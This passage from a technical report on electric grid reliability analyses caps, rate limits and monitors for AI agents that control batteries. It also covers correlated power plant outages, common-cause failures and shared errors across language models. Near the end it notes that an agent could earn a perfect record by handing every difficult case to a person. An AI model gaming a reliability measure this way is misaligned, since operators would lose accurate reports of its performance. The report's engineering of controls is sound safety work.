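largest swing = sum over all devices of (maximum output − minimum output)

Charging counts as negative output, so switching 1,000 megawatts of batteries from full discharge to full charge reduces output by 1,000 − (−1,000) = 2,000 megawatts. On a grid secured against a sudden loss of 2,000 megawatts, one agent can therefore control at most 1,000 megawatts of batteries, and nothing else. It could instead control 600 megawatts of batteries, which count as 1,200, plus 500 megawatts of gas turbines and 300 megawatts of demand that it can switch off, for the same total of 2,000.

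The limit has to cover a sudden surplus of power as well as a sudden shortfall. Switching the batteries from charging at full power to discharging at full power creates a surplus of 2,000 megawatts, and a grid with enough reserve to replace a large power plant may not be able to absorb that much. Location also matters, because if all the batteries connect through one line with a limit of 600 megawatts, the line will overload long before the reserves run out. Given the Iberian blackout, engineers would also want to check how the swing affects voltage.

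Grid software already controls far more than 2,000 megawatts. The programs that recalculate plant output every five minutes may direct a whole region's generation, so a cap of this kind would hold an AI agent to a stricter standard. One reason to do so is that batteries can switch between charging and discharging in under a second, while plants can follow a dispatch program only as fast as their turbines allow. Another is that engineers can inspect a dispatch program's equations, but nobody can read a learned model's behaviour from its weights. A company that wanted to give an agent the dispatch program's authority would need some other proof that a single bad output couldn't reach every plant at once.

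### Mistakes that coincide with other losses

If the grid can survive the agent's worst command, the agent no longer needs a failure rate of one in a billion. Each mistake still uses up the reserves, though, and leaves the grid exposed until operators restore them. If the agent makes a such mistakes a year, other large losses occur b times a year, and recovery takes T hours, then:

overlaps per year = 2 × a × b × T ÷ 8,760

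The factor of 2 is there because either event can come first. With one agent mistake and ten other large losses a year, and half an hour to recover from each, an overlap occurs about once in 880 years. With ten agent mistakes a year, it occurs about once in 88 years.

This assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the other losses. But the sudden loss of a power plant produces unusual readings, and an agent may be most likely to make mistakes when its inputs differ from its training data. If only 1% of those ten yearly losses led the agent to issue its worst command, the two would coincide once every ten years on average.

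Category P5 offers a precedent for planning for such a combination. The agent's largest swing plus the largest other loss would then have to stay within the secured amount. If a grid were secured against losing 3,000 megawatts and its largest plant produced 2,000, the agent could control 500 megawatts of batteries, which can swing by 1,000 megawatts between full charging and full discharging. If the grid were secured against only 2,000 megawatts, the agent could not control any batteries unless the operator bought more reserves. The cap also assumes that agents fail one at a time, which may not hold if several use the same model.

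### Rate limits

A limit on how fast the agent can change output reduces the swing it can cause before something stops it:

swing before it is stopped = permitted rate of change × time needed to stop the agent

If the limit is 100 megawatts a minute and a monitor stops a faulty agent within five minutes, the agent can change power output by only 500 megawatts, even if it controls a much larger fleet. If the monitor fails, the 1,000 megawatts of batteries take 20 minutes to switch between full discharge and full charge, which gives operators time to start other plants. The equipment that receives the commands has to enforce the limit, because a faulty agent might ignore a limit in its own software.

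Spain's experience supports limiting the rate of change as well as the total. The panel found that some generators without ramp limits changed their output so fast that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. A plant could do this without any equipment failing, just by following an ordinary schedule change. The panel recommended smoother changes in power, among other measures.

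Rate limits make a battery less useful, since much of its value lies in its speed. Companies could apply the limit only to the agent's commands and leave the fastest response to fixed controls at each battery, which react to frequency on their own. An agent that has to relieve an overload within minutes might still need a higher limit, so engineers would have to weigh the harm a wrong command could do at that rate against the harm from relieving the overload too slowly.

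A limit in megawatts per minute means little for a breaker, which is either open or closed. The equivalent is a minimum interval between switching actions, long enough to rerun the contingency program and confirm that the grid could survive another loss. Two wrong openings would then stay in category P6, which the grid must survive, as long as someone noticed the first and adjusted the grid before the second.

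### Many small devices under one controller

Contingency lists consist of physical equipment, and planners leave out anything too small to matter, so a 5-kilowatt home battery will never appear on one. But an agent that controls 200,000 of these batteries controls 1,000 megawatts and can cause the same 2,000-megawatt swing as before. Switching off just 60,000 home car chargers of 5 kilowatts each would reach the 300 megawatts at which a western control scheme stops counting as local.

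The Iberian blackout showed that small devices can together affect a grid even without a shared controller. In the last minute before the first large trip, net demand on Spain's local networks rose by about 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar systems each disconnected on their own when the voltage rose. Neither the national operator nor the local network companies could see or control most of these systems.

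The experts convened by Bell and colleagues had expected a similar problem on the demand side. Households normally switch devices on and off at different times, which smooths total demand. The experts warned that home automation and companies controlling many customers' devices could make these decisions more centrally and so reduce this variation in timing.

Grid companies could close the gap by listing the controller as a single element, with a size equal to its largest swing. They would need to know which software controls which devices, including devices enrolled with different companies that use the same agent. PRC-012 might not give them that information, because it applies to transmission owners, generator owners and distribution providers that own part of a scheme. A company that only runs software for home batteries may have no duties under it, however many megawatts its agent can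 move.

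## Generator outages that happen together

Operators who apply the N-1 criterion test one loss at a time. Planners who study resource adequacy allow for many power plants being out at once, but for decades they calculated the odds as if plants failed independently. Plants fail in groups in severe weather, and a model that omits this can make a serious shortage look hundreds of times rarer than it is.

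### How planners combine outage rates

Planners usually take about five years of records for each plant and reduce them to one number, the forced outage rate, which estimates how likely the plant is to be broken down when the grid needs it. They then add the plants one at a time to a table of outage probabilities, as Calabrese did in 1947. If a new plant has capacity C and outage rate q, then for every amount x:

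new probability that x megawatts are out = (1 − q) × old probability that x megawatts are out + q × old probability that x − C megawatts are out

The first term covers the case in which the new plant works, and the second the case in which it doesn't. Multiplying like this is valid only if the new plant's breakdowns are independent of the other plants' breakdowns. Murphy, Apt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Resource adequacy risks to the bulk power system in North America* that the method implicitly assumes this independence. A single average doesn't include the dates of the failures, so nobody can tell from it whether two plants tend to fail on the same day.

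Suppose a grid has ten equal plants and needs six of them to meet demand, so it runs short when five or more are out. Each plant is out 5% of the time. If outages are independent, the probability of a shortage on any day is about 0.00006, or one day in 43 years.

Now suppose that 2% of days are extreme, and that each plant is out half the time on those days. On the other days each is out about 4.1% of the time, so the average is still 5%. The chance that five or more are out on an extreme day is 0.623. Ordinary days add almost nothing, so the probability averaged over the year is about 0.02 × 0.623, or 0.0125. That is roughly 200 times higher than if outages were independent and each plant had a 5% chance of being out every day.

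| Plants out | Days per year if outages are independent | Days per year if 2% of days are extreme |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 31 | 29 |
| At least 3 | 4.2 | 9.3 |
| At least 4 | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| At least 5 | 0.023 | 4.6 |
| At least 7 | 0.00003 | 1.3 |

Days with at least two plants out are about equally common in both columns, so a planner who checked the independent model against everyday experience would see little wrong with it. Spare capacity also helps much less than it would if outages were independent. If the grid could withstand four outages instead of three, shortage days would fall by a factor of 16 in the independent model, but by only about a quarter with extreme days included.

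### The storms of February 2021 and December 2022

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas in the United States, investigated both storms with NERC. The figures below come from their reports, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) and *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023).

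| | February 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating units affected | 1,045 | 1,702 |
| Most unplanned outages at one time (megawatts) | 65,622 | 90,500 |
| Share of outages due to freezing | 44% | 31% |
| Share due to fuel | 31% | 24% |
| Share due to mechanical or electrical faults | 21% | 41% |
| Freezing failures at temperatures the unit was supposed to withstand | 81% | Over 75% |

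In 2021, Texas had an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity unavailable for more than two days, equal to almost half of its record winter demand. Many of the failures were connected through the gas supply. Wells froze, or their owners shut them to prevent damage. At the lowest point, gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was less than half its January average. Power plants then competed for the remaining gas with homes that needed it for heat. Load shedding made the shortage worse by cutting off electricity to some of the gas facilities that supplied the plants.

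In both storms, FERC and NERC found that mechanical and electrical faults became more common as the temperature fell, even though such faults look like the random failures that a forced outage rate is meant to describe.

During the outages of December 2022, 18% of the expected winter capacity in the US part of the eastern grid was unavailable, including plants that were already out of service. The unavailable capacity was 32,500 megawatts more than in the worst case of NERC's own winter assessment, which combined low plant output, low wind and gas shortages.

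Imports from neighbouring grids failed for the same reason. On the afternoon of 23 December, two Kentucky utilities lost 400 megawatts of imports from PJM because PJM's plants were breaking down. The Tennessee Valley Authority replaced the power, but by about 6 p.m. it was running short too, and the Kentucky utilities had to shed load. More than 150 of the units meant to restart the grid after a total blackout also had outages during the storm.

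### Testing independence in outage records

Two disasters don't prove that outages are linked in general. Murphy and colleagues tested whether they are, using records of about 8,000 generating units in the United States and Canada from 2012 to 2015. They built a new history for each unit from randomly drawn blocks of hours in its own record, then added up the new histories across each region. This preserved how each unit tended to fail but removed any link between units. They repeated the process 1,000 times to estimate how much capacity could be out at once by chance, and compared the results with the actual outages.

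Real outages exceeded the 99% limit of the shuffled outages in six of eight regions. A second test, which simulated random failures from each unit's failure rate, rejected independence in seven. After the researchers removed data from Hurricane Sandy and the very cold January of 2014, the first test still rejected independence in five regions and the second in seven. The researchers found linked failures in every season, so winter-proofing alone would not eliminate them.

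Only Florida passed every version of the two tests over the full period. The researchers warned against reading much into a region's good result, because four years is a short record. The western grid passed the first test, but in September 2011, just before the data began, it lost 7,000 megawatts in one disturbance, more than at any time in those four years. *Modeling Dependent Outages of Electric Power Plants*, an analysis of Texas and the West, also found strong evidence that plants using the same fuel tend to fail together.

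### Outage rates that depend on the weather

Planners can replace the fixed outage rate with one that changes with the temperature. Murphy, Sowell and Apt (2019), in *A time-dependent model of generator failures and recoveries captures correlated events*, did this for 1,845 PJM generators, using 23 years of records. For each generator, they estimated two probabilities for every hour: that it fails if it is working, and that it recovers if it is not. The first has the form:

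probability of failing in the next hour = 1 ÷ (1 + e^index)

The index depends on demand and on how far the temperature is above or below 18.3°C. In an invented example, if severe cold lowered a plant's index from 7 to 4, its chance of failing in the next hour would rise from 0.09% to 1.8%. Temperature mattered for every type of generator, most of all for gas and diesel units in the cold and nuclear units in the heat. The model predicted outages much better than the standard method.

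How quickly a generator recovers matters as much as how often it fails. PJM (2023) showed its members a unit that failed more often in both extreme heat and extreme cold. The unit came back sooner in the heat but stayed out in the cold, so it spent more time out of service in winter.

In a model like this, plants fail together only because they share the same weather. Once temperature and demand are fixed, the model treats their outages as independent. In the ten-plant example, each plant has a one-in-two chance of failing on an extreme day, so the model would put the chance of losing all ten at one in 1,024. If all ten depended on one gas pipeline that failed on half of those days, the chance would be one in two. Each plant's outage rate would be the same in both cases, so planners couldn't detect the shared pipeline from those rates. EPRI's *Exploring the Impacts of Extreme Events, Natural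 Gas Fuel and Other Contingencies* makes a similar criticism of planning methods in general, and includes cyber attacks among the events that can disable several units.

Better outage models can also save money. *Resource adequacy implications of temperature-dependent electric generator availability* (Murphy, Lavin and Apt, 2020) found that ignoring temperature creates a substantial risk of shortages, but that PJM could buy less capacity if it set a separate target for each month. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, PJM's reserve margin could fall from 26.6% to 22.9%, saving $315 million a year. The researchers called for further study of long spells of extreme weather, which cause the largest shortages.

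### How few extreme events the records hold

Running a study on 40 or more years of weather lets planners include cold spells in which demand rises, wind drops and plants fail at the same time. This works only if the study's outage rates also vary with the weather. Otherwise the model would combine the demand of a 2021 storm with the plant outage rates expected in April.

Even a long record contains very few of the worst storms. If planners find one in 40 years of data, the true average interval could be anywhere from about 7 to 1,600 years at 95% confidence. Simulating 10,000 years doesn't narrow that range, because a program that draws on 40 real winters uses each of them about 250 times. That is why ERCOT's proposal to give less weight to the 1980s could change its results so much.

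Outage records are shorter than weather records. Deyoe (2024), of the consultancy Telos Energy, found 11 days between 2016 and 2023 (about 0.4% of all days) when more than 14% of a fleet was on forced outage. Several of those days may belong to the same storm, so there may have been even fewer separate events. Plants also change, so a failure rate measured at −15°C may no longer apply after the owner insulates the pipes.

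### Capacity credit

If plants fail when the grid most needs them, planners should count less of their capacity. The share they do count is called the capacity credit. Brito-Pereira and colleagues describe the usual way to calculate it:

1. Add a small amount of the technology to the simulated grid and record how much the shortfall measure improves.
2. Add the same amount of perfect capacity, which never breaks down, to the original grid instead, and record that improvement.
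3. Divide the first improvement by the second.

In the ten-plant example, an eleventh plant of the same kind would earn a credit of 95% if outages were independent. With extreme days it would earn about 50%, even though it still works 95% of the time. Almost all shortages now fall on extreme days, when it works only half the time.

The result also depends on which measure of unserved energy planners limit. Brito-Pereira and colleagues simulated a grid on which gas plants lost 80% of their availability for three days in 2.5% of scenarios. Limiting average unserved energy led to less gas capacity in the model than setting no limit. Limiting the average unserved energy in the worst 5% of scenarios reduced gas capacity much further.

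Grid Strategies, a consultancy, calculated that during a storm in January 2026, PJM's gas plants produced 82% of their credited capacity at the peak and its wind farms produced 45%. Wind had the lower outage rate, at 7% compared with 12% for gas, according to testimony to Congress by Goggin (2026). Low wind speeds would explain why wind farms still produced a smaller share of their credit, since a working turbine produces little in light wind. Gas had the larger shortfall in megawatts, at 14,000 compared with about 2,300 for wind. A credit is an average over many critical hours, so one peak can't show that it was wrong.

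### Winterisation rules and the storm of January 2026

Capacity credit changes how much planners buy, whereas winterisation rules are meant to stop plants from failing. FERC approved the first such standard in August 2021. It required generators to have a cold-weather plan covering freeze protection, fuel and operating temperatures, according to S&P Global (2021). The investigators of the Texas storm went further, recommending that owners protect the parts most likely to freeze, retrofit existing plants to run at specified temperatures, and correct the cause of any freezing failure.

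Early results were modest, with outages in the winter of 2024–25 in line with past winters, according to NERC's *2025 Cold Weather Data Collection and Analysis Informational Filing* (2025). NERC also wanted to check whether some generator owners in the southern United States had calculated their design temperatures correctly. Many units froze in 2021 and 2022 at temperatures they were supposed to withstand, so a unit's temperature rating is weak evidence that it will keep running in the cold. FERC has no jurisdiction over the owners of gas wells and processing plants, so its standards don't address one of the main shared causes of outages.

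The grid fared much better in Winter Storm Fern in January 2026. Texas had no energy emergency and no systemwide outages, according to ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026). NERC's chief executive told Congress that operators across the affected regions declared 26 energy emergencies between 24 January and 3 February but shed no load (Robb, 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*). About a million people still lost power because ice brought down local lines. Unlike in 2022, power from other regions helped prevent planned blackouts (Howland, 2026, *Unplanned power plant outages fell sharply during 2025/26 winter storms*).

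FERC credited the new standards and better preparation, along with emergency orders that made more plants available. Their effects are hard to separate from luck. Robb called the storm a near miss and noted that it was milder than forecast and that closed schools and businesses had reduced demand. Many plants still failed together, and FERC found the outages comparable to those of January 2025, which peaked at 71,022 megawatts according to FERC and NERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events*. Power Magazine reported that for several days all gas-fired generation in New England depended on scheduled deliveries of liquefied gas, so a single disruption could have affected many plants.

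### When a component fails

An average failure rate is enough to predict harm only if a component is equally likely to fail in all conditions, or if the grid needs it equally in all of them. Otherwise, engineers have to calculate:

failures that matter per year = sum over all conditions of (demands per year in that condition × probability of failure in that condition)

If the AI agent that faces 12 overloads a year failed 1% of the time in all conditions, it would miss 0.12 of them a year. Suppose instead that it fails 0.5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 25% of the time in the 2% of hours when the grid is under severe stress. Its average failure rate is still about 1%, but if nine of the 12 overloads occur in those hours, it will miss 3 × 0.005 + 9 × 0.25, or about 2.3 a year, 19 times as many.

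A component with a higher average failure rate can therefore be the safer choice. A plant that is out 10% of the time, always in mild weather, is more useful in a winter emergency than one that is out 5% of the time, mostly in storms. The same applies to an agent that often stops on quiet nights but works reliably when lines are out of service.

To set a limit this way, a grid company has to define the stressed conditions in advance, using measurements such as temperature, reserves or the number of lines out of service, and set a separate failure limit for them. Power plant owners had decades of records and still misjudged how their plants would perform in the cold, so a developer's claim that an agent will work in an emergency deserves at least as much doubt as a plant owner's.

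## Software and AI agents that fail together

Severe weather can disable many power plants at once, but software-controlled devices can fail together on any day. If they follow the same rule and receive the same signal, they all respond the same way within a fraction of a second. Grids have already lost more than 1,000 megawatts at a time this way, first from solar plants and later from data centres.

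### Identical settings on real grids

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut Fire reached a group of transmission lines in southern California and caused a short circuit on one of them. Relays cleared the short circuit in about 0.04 seconds. Although it didn't directly disconnect any solar plants, the grid lost 1,178 megawatts of solar power, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

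About 700 megawatts of this loss came from a false measurement. Solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, causing many inverters to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds at that level. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. About 450 megawatts more came from inverters that paused their output because the voltage was low.

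The event involved 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers, according to NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018). Buying from different manufacturers gave little protection, because many manufacturers had read the same grid standard as requiring inverters to trip instantly at 57 hertz. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters may trip at that frequency but don't have to. Once the grid operators knew what to look for, they found 11 such losses between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire.

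Data centres later did much the same on the demand side. On 10 July 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a power line in Virginia. Automatic equipment switched the line back on several times in case the fault had cleared, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* explains that many data centres count such dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, switch to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, most of it at the third dip.

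*A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) reported that about 70 data centres dropped off the grid that day, and about 40 dropped off after another line fault in February 2025. PJM puts the second loss at about 1,500 megawatts too.

The largest event came on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from a Virginia line. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary timeline. Data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power, which raised the voltage on the grid. About a minute later, the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to leave the grid. The relays worked as designed throughout.

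On 4 May, NERC issued an alert about data centres and similar loads at Level 3, its highest level, which it had used only twice before. Planning studies had not predicted the load losses NERC had analysed since 2022, according to its *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). The alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions for grid companies. One is to identify credible events in which the combined loss of these loads would break planning criteria, and add those events to the contingency list. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions.

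Binding rules are arriving more slowly. ERCOT's *Large Computational Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026), a Texas rule approved in July, bars large computing sites from tripping on an instantaneous frequency measurement. That flaw disconnected the inverters ten years earlier. The rule exempts many sites that were already connected or had signed agreements by November 2025. In September, PJM (2026) proposed requirements that would also cover existing sites, but it still has to agree on a transition plan with them.

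### The beta factor

A common-cause failure is the failure of several components for one shared reason, at or near the same time. The simplest way to include it in a calculation is the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners. If each of two components fails with probability p when needed, then:

probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β) × p)²

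Suppose a grid company installs two redundant controllers, and each fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. If 5% of each controller's failures are shared with the other (a beta factor of 5%), the probability that both fail is 0.00005 + 0.00095², or about 51 in a million. The first term covers shared failures and accounts for about 50 of the 51, while the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide.

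| Beta factor | Both of two controllers fail (per million demands) | All of three controllers fail (per million demands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 11 | 10 |
| 5% | 51 | 50 |
| 20% | 201 | 200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A third controller would make failure 1,000 times rarer if the controllers failed independently, but at a beta factor of 5% it prevents only about one more failure per million demands. The company would prevent far more failures by finding and removing a shared cause.

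For conventional equipment, engineers estimate beta from maintenance records. For each failure in a redundant group, they check whether the other units failed from the same cause. Suppose the records for many pairs of relays contain 200 individual failures, including five occasions when both relays in a pair failed from one cause. Those five occasions account for ten of the 200 failures, so beta is 5%. With so few shared events, the true value could be between about 2% and 12%. Nuclear operators pool their records across countries to reduce this uncertainty. Where there are too few records, engineers can score an installation on a checklist, with points for physical separation, different designs and separate maintenance, and convert the score into a beta.

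No comparable record exists for AI agents on power grids. Very few agents control equipment, and their owners have no shared database of failures. An agent's failure record can also lose its value with each new version, whereas a relay design may stay in service for decades. If two agents run the same model on the same data, they will share many errors, so their beta factor could be close to 100%. For agents built on different models, the nearest evidence comes from experiments on software and tests of language models.

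### Programs written independently

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer takes a majority vote of the results. If the programs fail independently, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write, without communicating with one another, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independence would predict. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the shared failures (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding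 Agents*, 2026).

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had offered a theoretical explanation, which is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If a program chosen at random fails on a given input with probability d, then:

probability that two programs both fail = (average of d)² + variance of d

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each program fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, even though their failures are independent on any particular input. Power plants that fail independently at each temperature still fail together in a cold snap for the same mathematical reason.

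Later researchers disagreed about what the experiment implied. Littlewood and Miller argued that teams using deliberately different methods might do better. Bishop put much of the blame on gaps and ambiguities in specifications, which separating the teams would not fix. Hatton accepted that failures weren't independent but showed that several versions could still be usefully more reliable than one.

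Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

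Voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a group of three using majority voting failed on an average of 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one input in a million, so the threefold improvement was much smaller than independence would have produced.

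Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain they would expect if the programs failed independently, and the figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Changing the model mattered much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

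These experiments tested finished programs. Agents making decisions on a live grid work from changing data, so their errors could overlap either more or less than these programs' errors did.

### Shared errors between language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. For each pair of models on a leaderboard, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

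| | First leaderboard | Second leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
| Added by a shared developer | 2 percentage points | 7 percentage points |

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they had different developers and designs. On the first leaderboard, agreement was about 5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, a larger difference than the one associated with a shared developer. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong.

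These percentages are useful for judging how well a vote or comparison between agents would catch mistakes, because two agents that make the same mistake produce no disagreement to alert an operator. They can't serve as beta factors, because they are calculated only from cases in which both models failed.

Newer models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but that answer often lost the vote.

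To calculate how often two models fail together, engineers need each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula:

probability that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. If two controllers each fail once in 1,000 demands, a correlation of 0.05 gives 51 joint failures per million demands, the same as a beta factor of 5%. The correlation and the beta factor are almost interchangeable when failures are rare and equally common in both components.

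Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, reading the models' internal activity as well as their answers. With one method of reading that activity, errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted was similar, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families. The models made so many errors that many overlapped by chance, and choosing a more accurate partner could matter more than choosing a less similar one.

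Correlation would matter much more for rare failures. If each model failed one time in 1,000, the formula gives 361 joint failures in a million for a correlation of 0.36 and 261 for 0.26, compared with one for independent models. Adding a second model from another family would then make a complete failure about four times rarer, rather than the 1,000 times calculated for independent models. However, these correlations come from tests on which models often fail, and they may not hold for rare mistakes on a grid.

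The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They showed both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accepted both claims, they had to share an error. A grid company could do this with pairs such as "line A carries more power than line B" and "line A carries less power than line B". The method can't detect an error if both models consistently choose the wrong claim.

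### Agents that affect one another

The way agents divide work can also cause failures. If one agent approves maintenance outages and another prepares switching orders, each might rely on the other to check that outages don't conflict. A company can guard against this with little effort by assigning each check to a named agent or person.

Agents can also overreact together even when each one's action would be reasonable alone. Suppose a line is overloaded by 200 megawatts and four agents control batteries nearby. Each detects the overload and shifts 200 megawatts away from the line. Together they shift 800 megawatts, which could overload another line. Testing each agent alone would show no failure, and a beta factor would not include this case because no component has failed. To find this problem, engineers have to test the agents together on a simulated grid.

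In the data-centre event of July 2026, the first data centres to disconnect from the grid raised the voltage, which caused others to disconnect. Agents that respond to the same voltage or price could trigger one another in a similar way. A central coordinator could prevent this by dividing the response among them, but its failure would affect every agent.

### Causes that agents could share

Many vendors build agents on a base model, a general-purpose model trained by another company, so two products with different names may contain the same model.

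| Shared cause | How agents could fail together | Would a different base model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Several agents misread the same unusual situation | Partly, since different models share many errors |
| Provider outage | Every agent running on one provider's servers stops at once | Yes, if it runs on separate servers |
| Simultaneous update | A new version brings the same fault to every agent on one day | Yes, if its updates come on other dates |
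| Common data feed | One wrong measurement misleads every agent that reads it | Very little |
| Common instructions | Agents apply the same mistaken reading of a grid rule | Very little |

The Blue Cut Fire event combined the last two causes. The inverters incorrectly measured the same distorted wave, and many of their makers had misinterpreted the same standard. A second agent that checks the first would be just as vulnerable to such errors if it used the same data.

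A provider outage is easier to notice than a shared misreading, but it can still remove a lot of control at a bad time, especially if all the batteries the agents manage stop when they lose contact.

### Diversity, staggered updates and caps

Using different models is worth doing, but the evidence doesn't support multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often they fail together. A company should count only the reduction in joint failures that it has measured on grid tasks, with enough hard cases to reveal shared errors. Adding a weak second model can also make decisions worse. In the Colombian test, the vote of 15 models did worse than the best model alone. On a grid, two weaker agents might outvote a better one and block a correct emergency action.

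Diversity also raises running costs, because staff have to test and maintain several systems. Each system has faults of its own, so the company may have more small failures even as it has fewer large ones. That is worthwhile only if the small failures stay local.

Staggered updates deal with a narrower problem and are easier to justify. The amount of equipment exposed to a faulty new version is:

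exposed capacity = capacity updated at each stage × number of stages begun before someone finds the fault

Suppose ten agents run on the same model and each controls 200 megawatts. If the developer updates them all overnight, a fault in the update can affect all 2,000 megawatts. If the grid company instead updates one agent a week and finds the fault within the first week, the fault affects only 200 megawatts. To do this, the grid company needs a contract that lets it decide when to install a new version, because a provider that hosts the model could otherwise change it for everyone at once.

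Staggering works only if the fault shows up during the rollout. If an update handles winter emergencies badly, a ten-week rollout in a mild autumn could miss the problem. Companies would therefore have to test the new version on past emergencies at each stage. They would also need a faster rollout for urgent security fixes, because leaving a known weakness open for ten weeks may be more dangerous than a faulty update.

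A cap on how much capacity one model may control doesn't require an estimate of the chance of a shared failure. Suppose a grid can withstand a sudden change of 2,000 megawatts, and four companies each use an agent to control 500 megawatts of batteries. Each agent's largest swing, from full discharge to full charge, is 1,000 megawatts, which is within the limit. If all four agents use the same base model, a shared error could cause a swing of 4,000 megawatts. To keep the swing within 2,000 megawatts, a cap would limit the model to 1,000 megawatts of batteries, or 250 for each company.

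Limits on each agent's failure rate do not account for whether agents fail together. Suppose ten agents each cause a 100-megawatt outage once in ten years, and every outage lasts equally long. If they fail separately, customers have one small outage a year on average. If they always fail together, customers have one 1,000-megawatt outage every ten years. The agents' failure rates and the expected unserved energy are the same in both cases. But on a frequency-severity line with a slope of 1.5, the larger outage would have to be about 32 times rarer than the smaller one, and it is only ten times rarer.

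The main objection to a cap is that it could force some companies to use a worse model, or keep them from using an agent at all if only a few models are good enough. Someone would also have to keep a register of which model runs in each agent and how much equipment each agent controls. Vendors may not want to reveal this information, and a grid operator has no direct way to check it. In its alert, NERC asks planners to do something similar for data centres by collecting their protection settings and studying the effect of losing them together.

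Even an accurate register could miss that models with different names make nearly the same mistakes, like the pair from Google and Writer. Regulators could test models on the same set of simulated emergencies and apply one cap to any group that tends to fail in the same emergencies. Several groups could still fail together, so the total capacity under AI control would need its own limit unless planners accepted that risk.

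## Measuring how often an AI agent fails

A limit on an agent's failure rate is useful only if someone can measure that rate. Developers usually publish the share of test tasks that an agent completes correctly instead. Even at 99% accuracy, an agent that makes a decision every five minutes would get about three of its 288 daily decisions wrong.

### What a score leaves out

Three errors a day come to about 1,100 a year. To make only one a year, the agent would have to be right about 99.999% of the time. Many of the errors might be harmless, such as a battery setting that is slightly too low, but an average score counts them the same as disconnecting the wrong power line.

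Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. An incident count also needs a measure of exposure, such as hours of work or calls to software tools. Most reports of AI incidents leave out this measure.

They also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent notices that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person. This makes sense for reviewing maintenance requests, where the person has plenty of time. In an emergency, though, the handover may come too late. An agent could also earn a perfect record by handing over every difficult case. Grid companies should therefore record handovers separately, along with how much time the operator had left to act.

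### Consistency and repeated success

Rabanser and colleagues have developed the most detailed set of measures for agents so far. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency, they give the agent the same task several times and calculate:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a particular task. The result is 1 if, on each task, the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time on every task.

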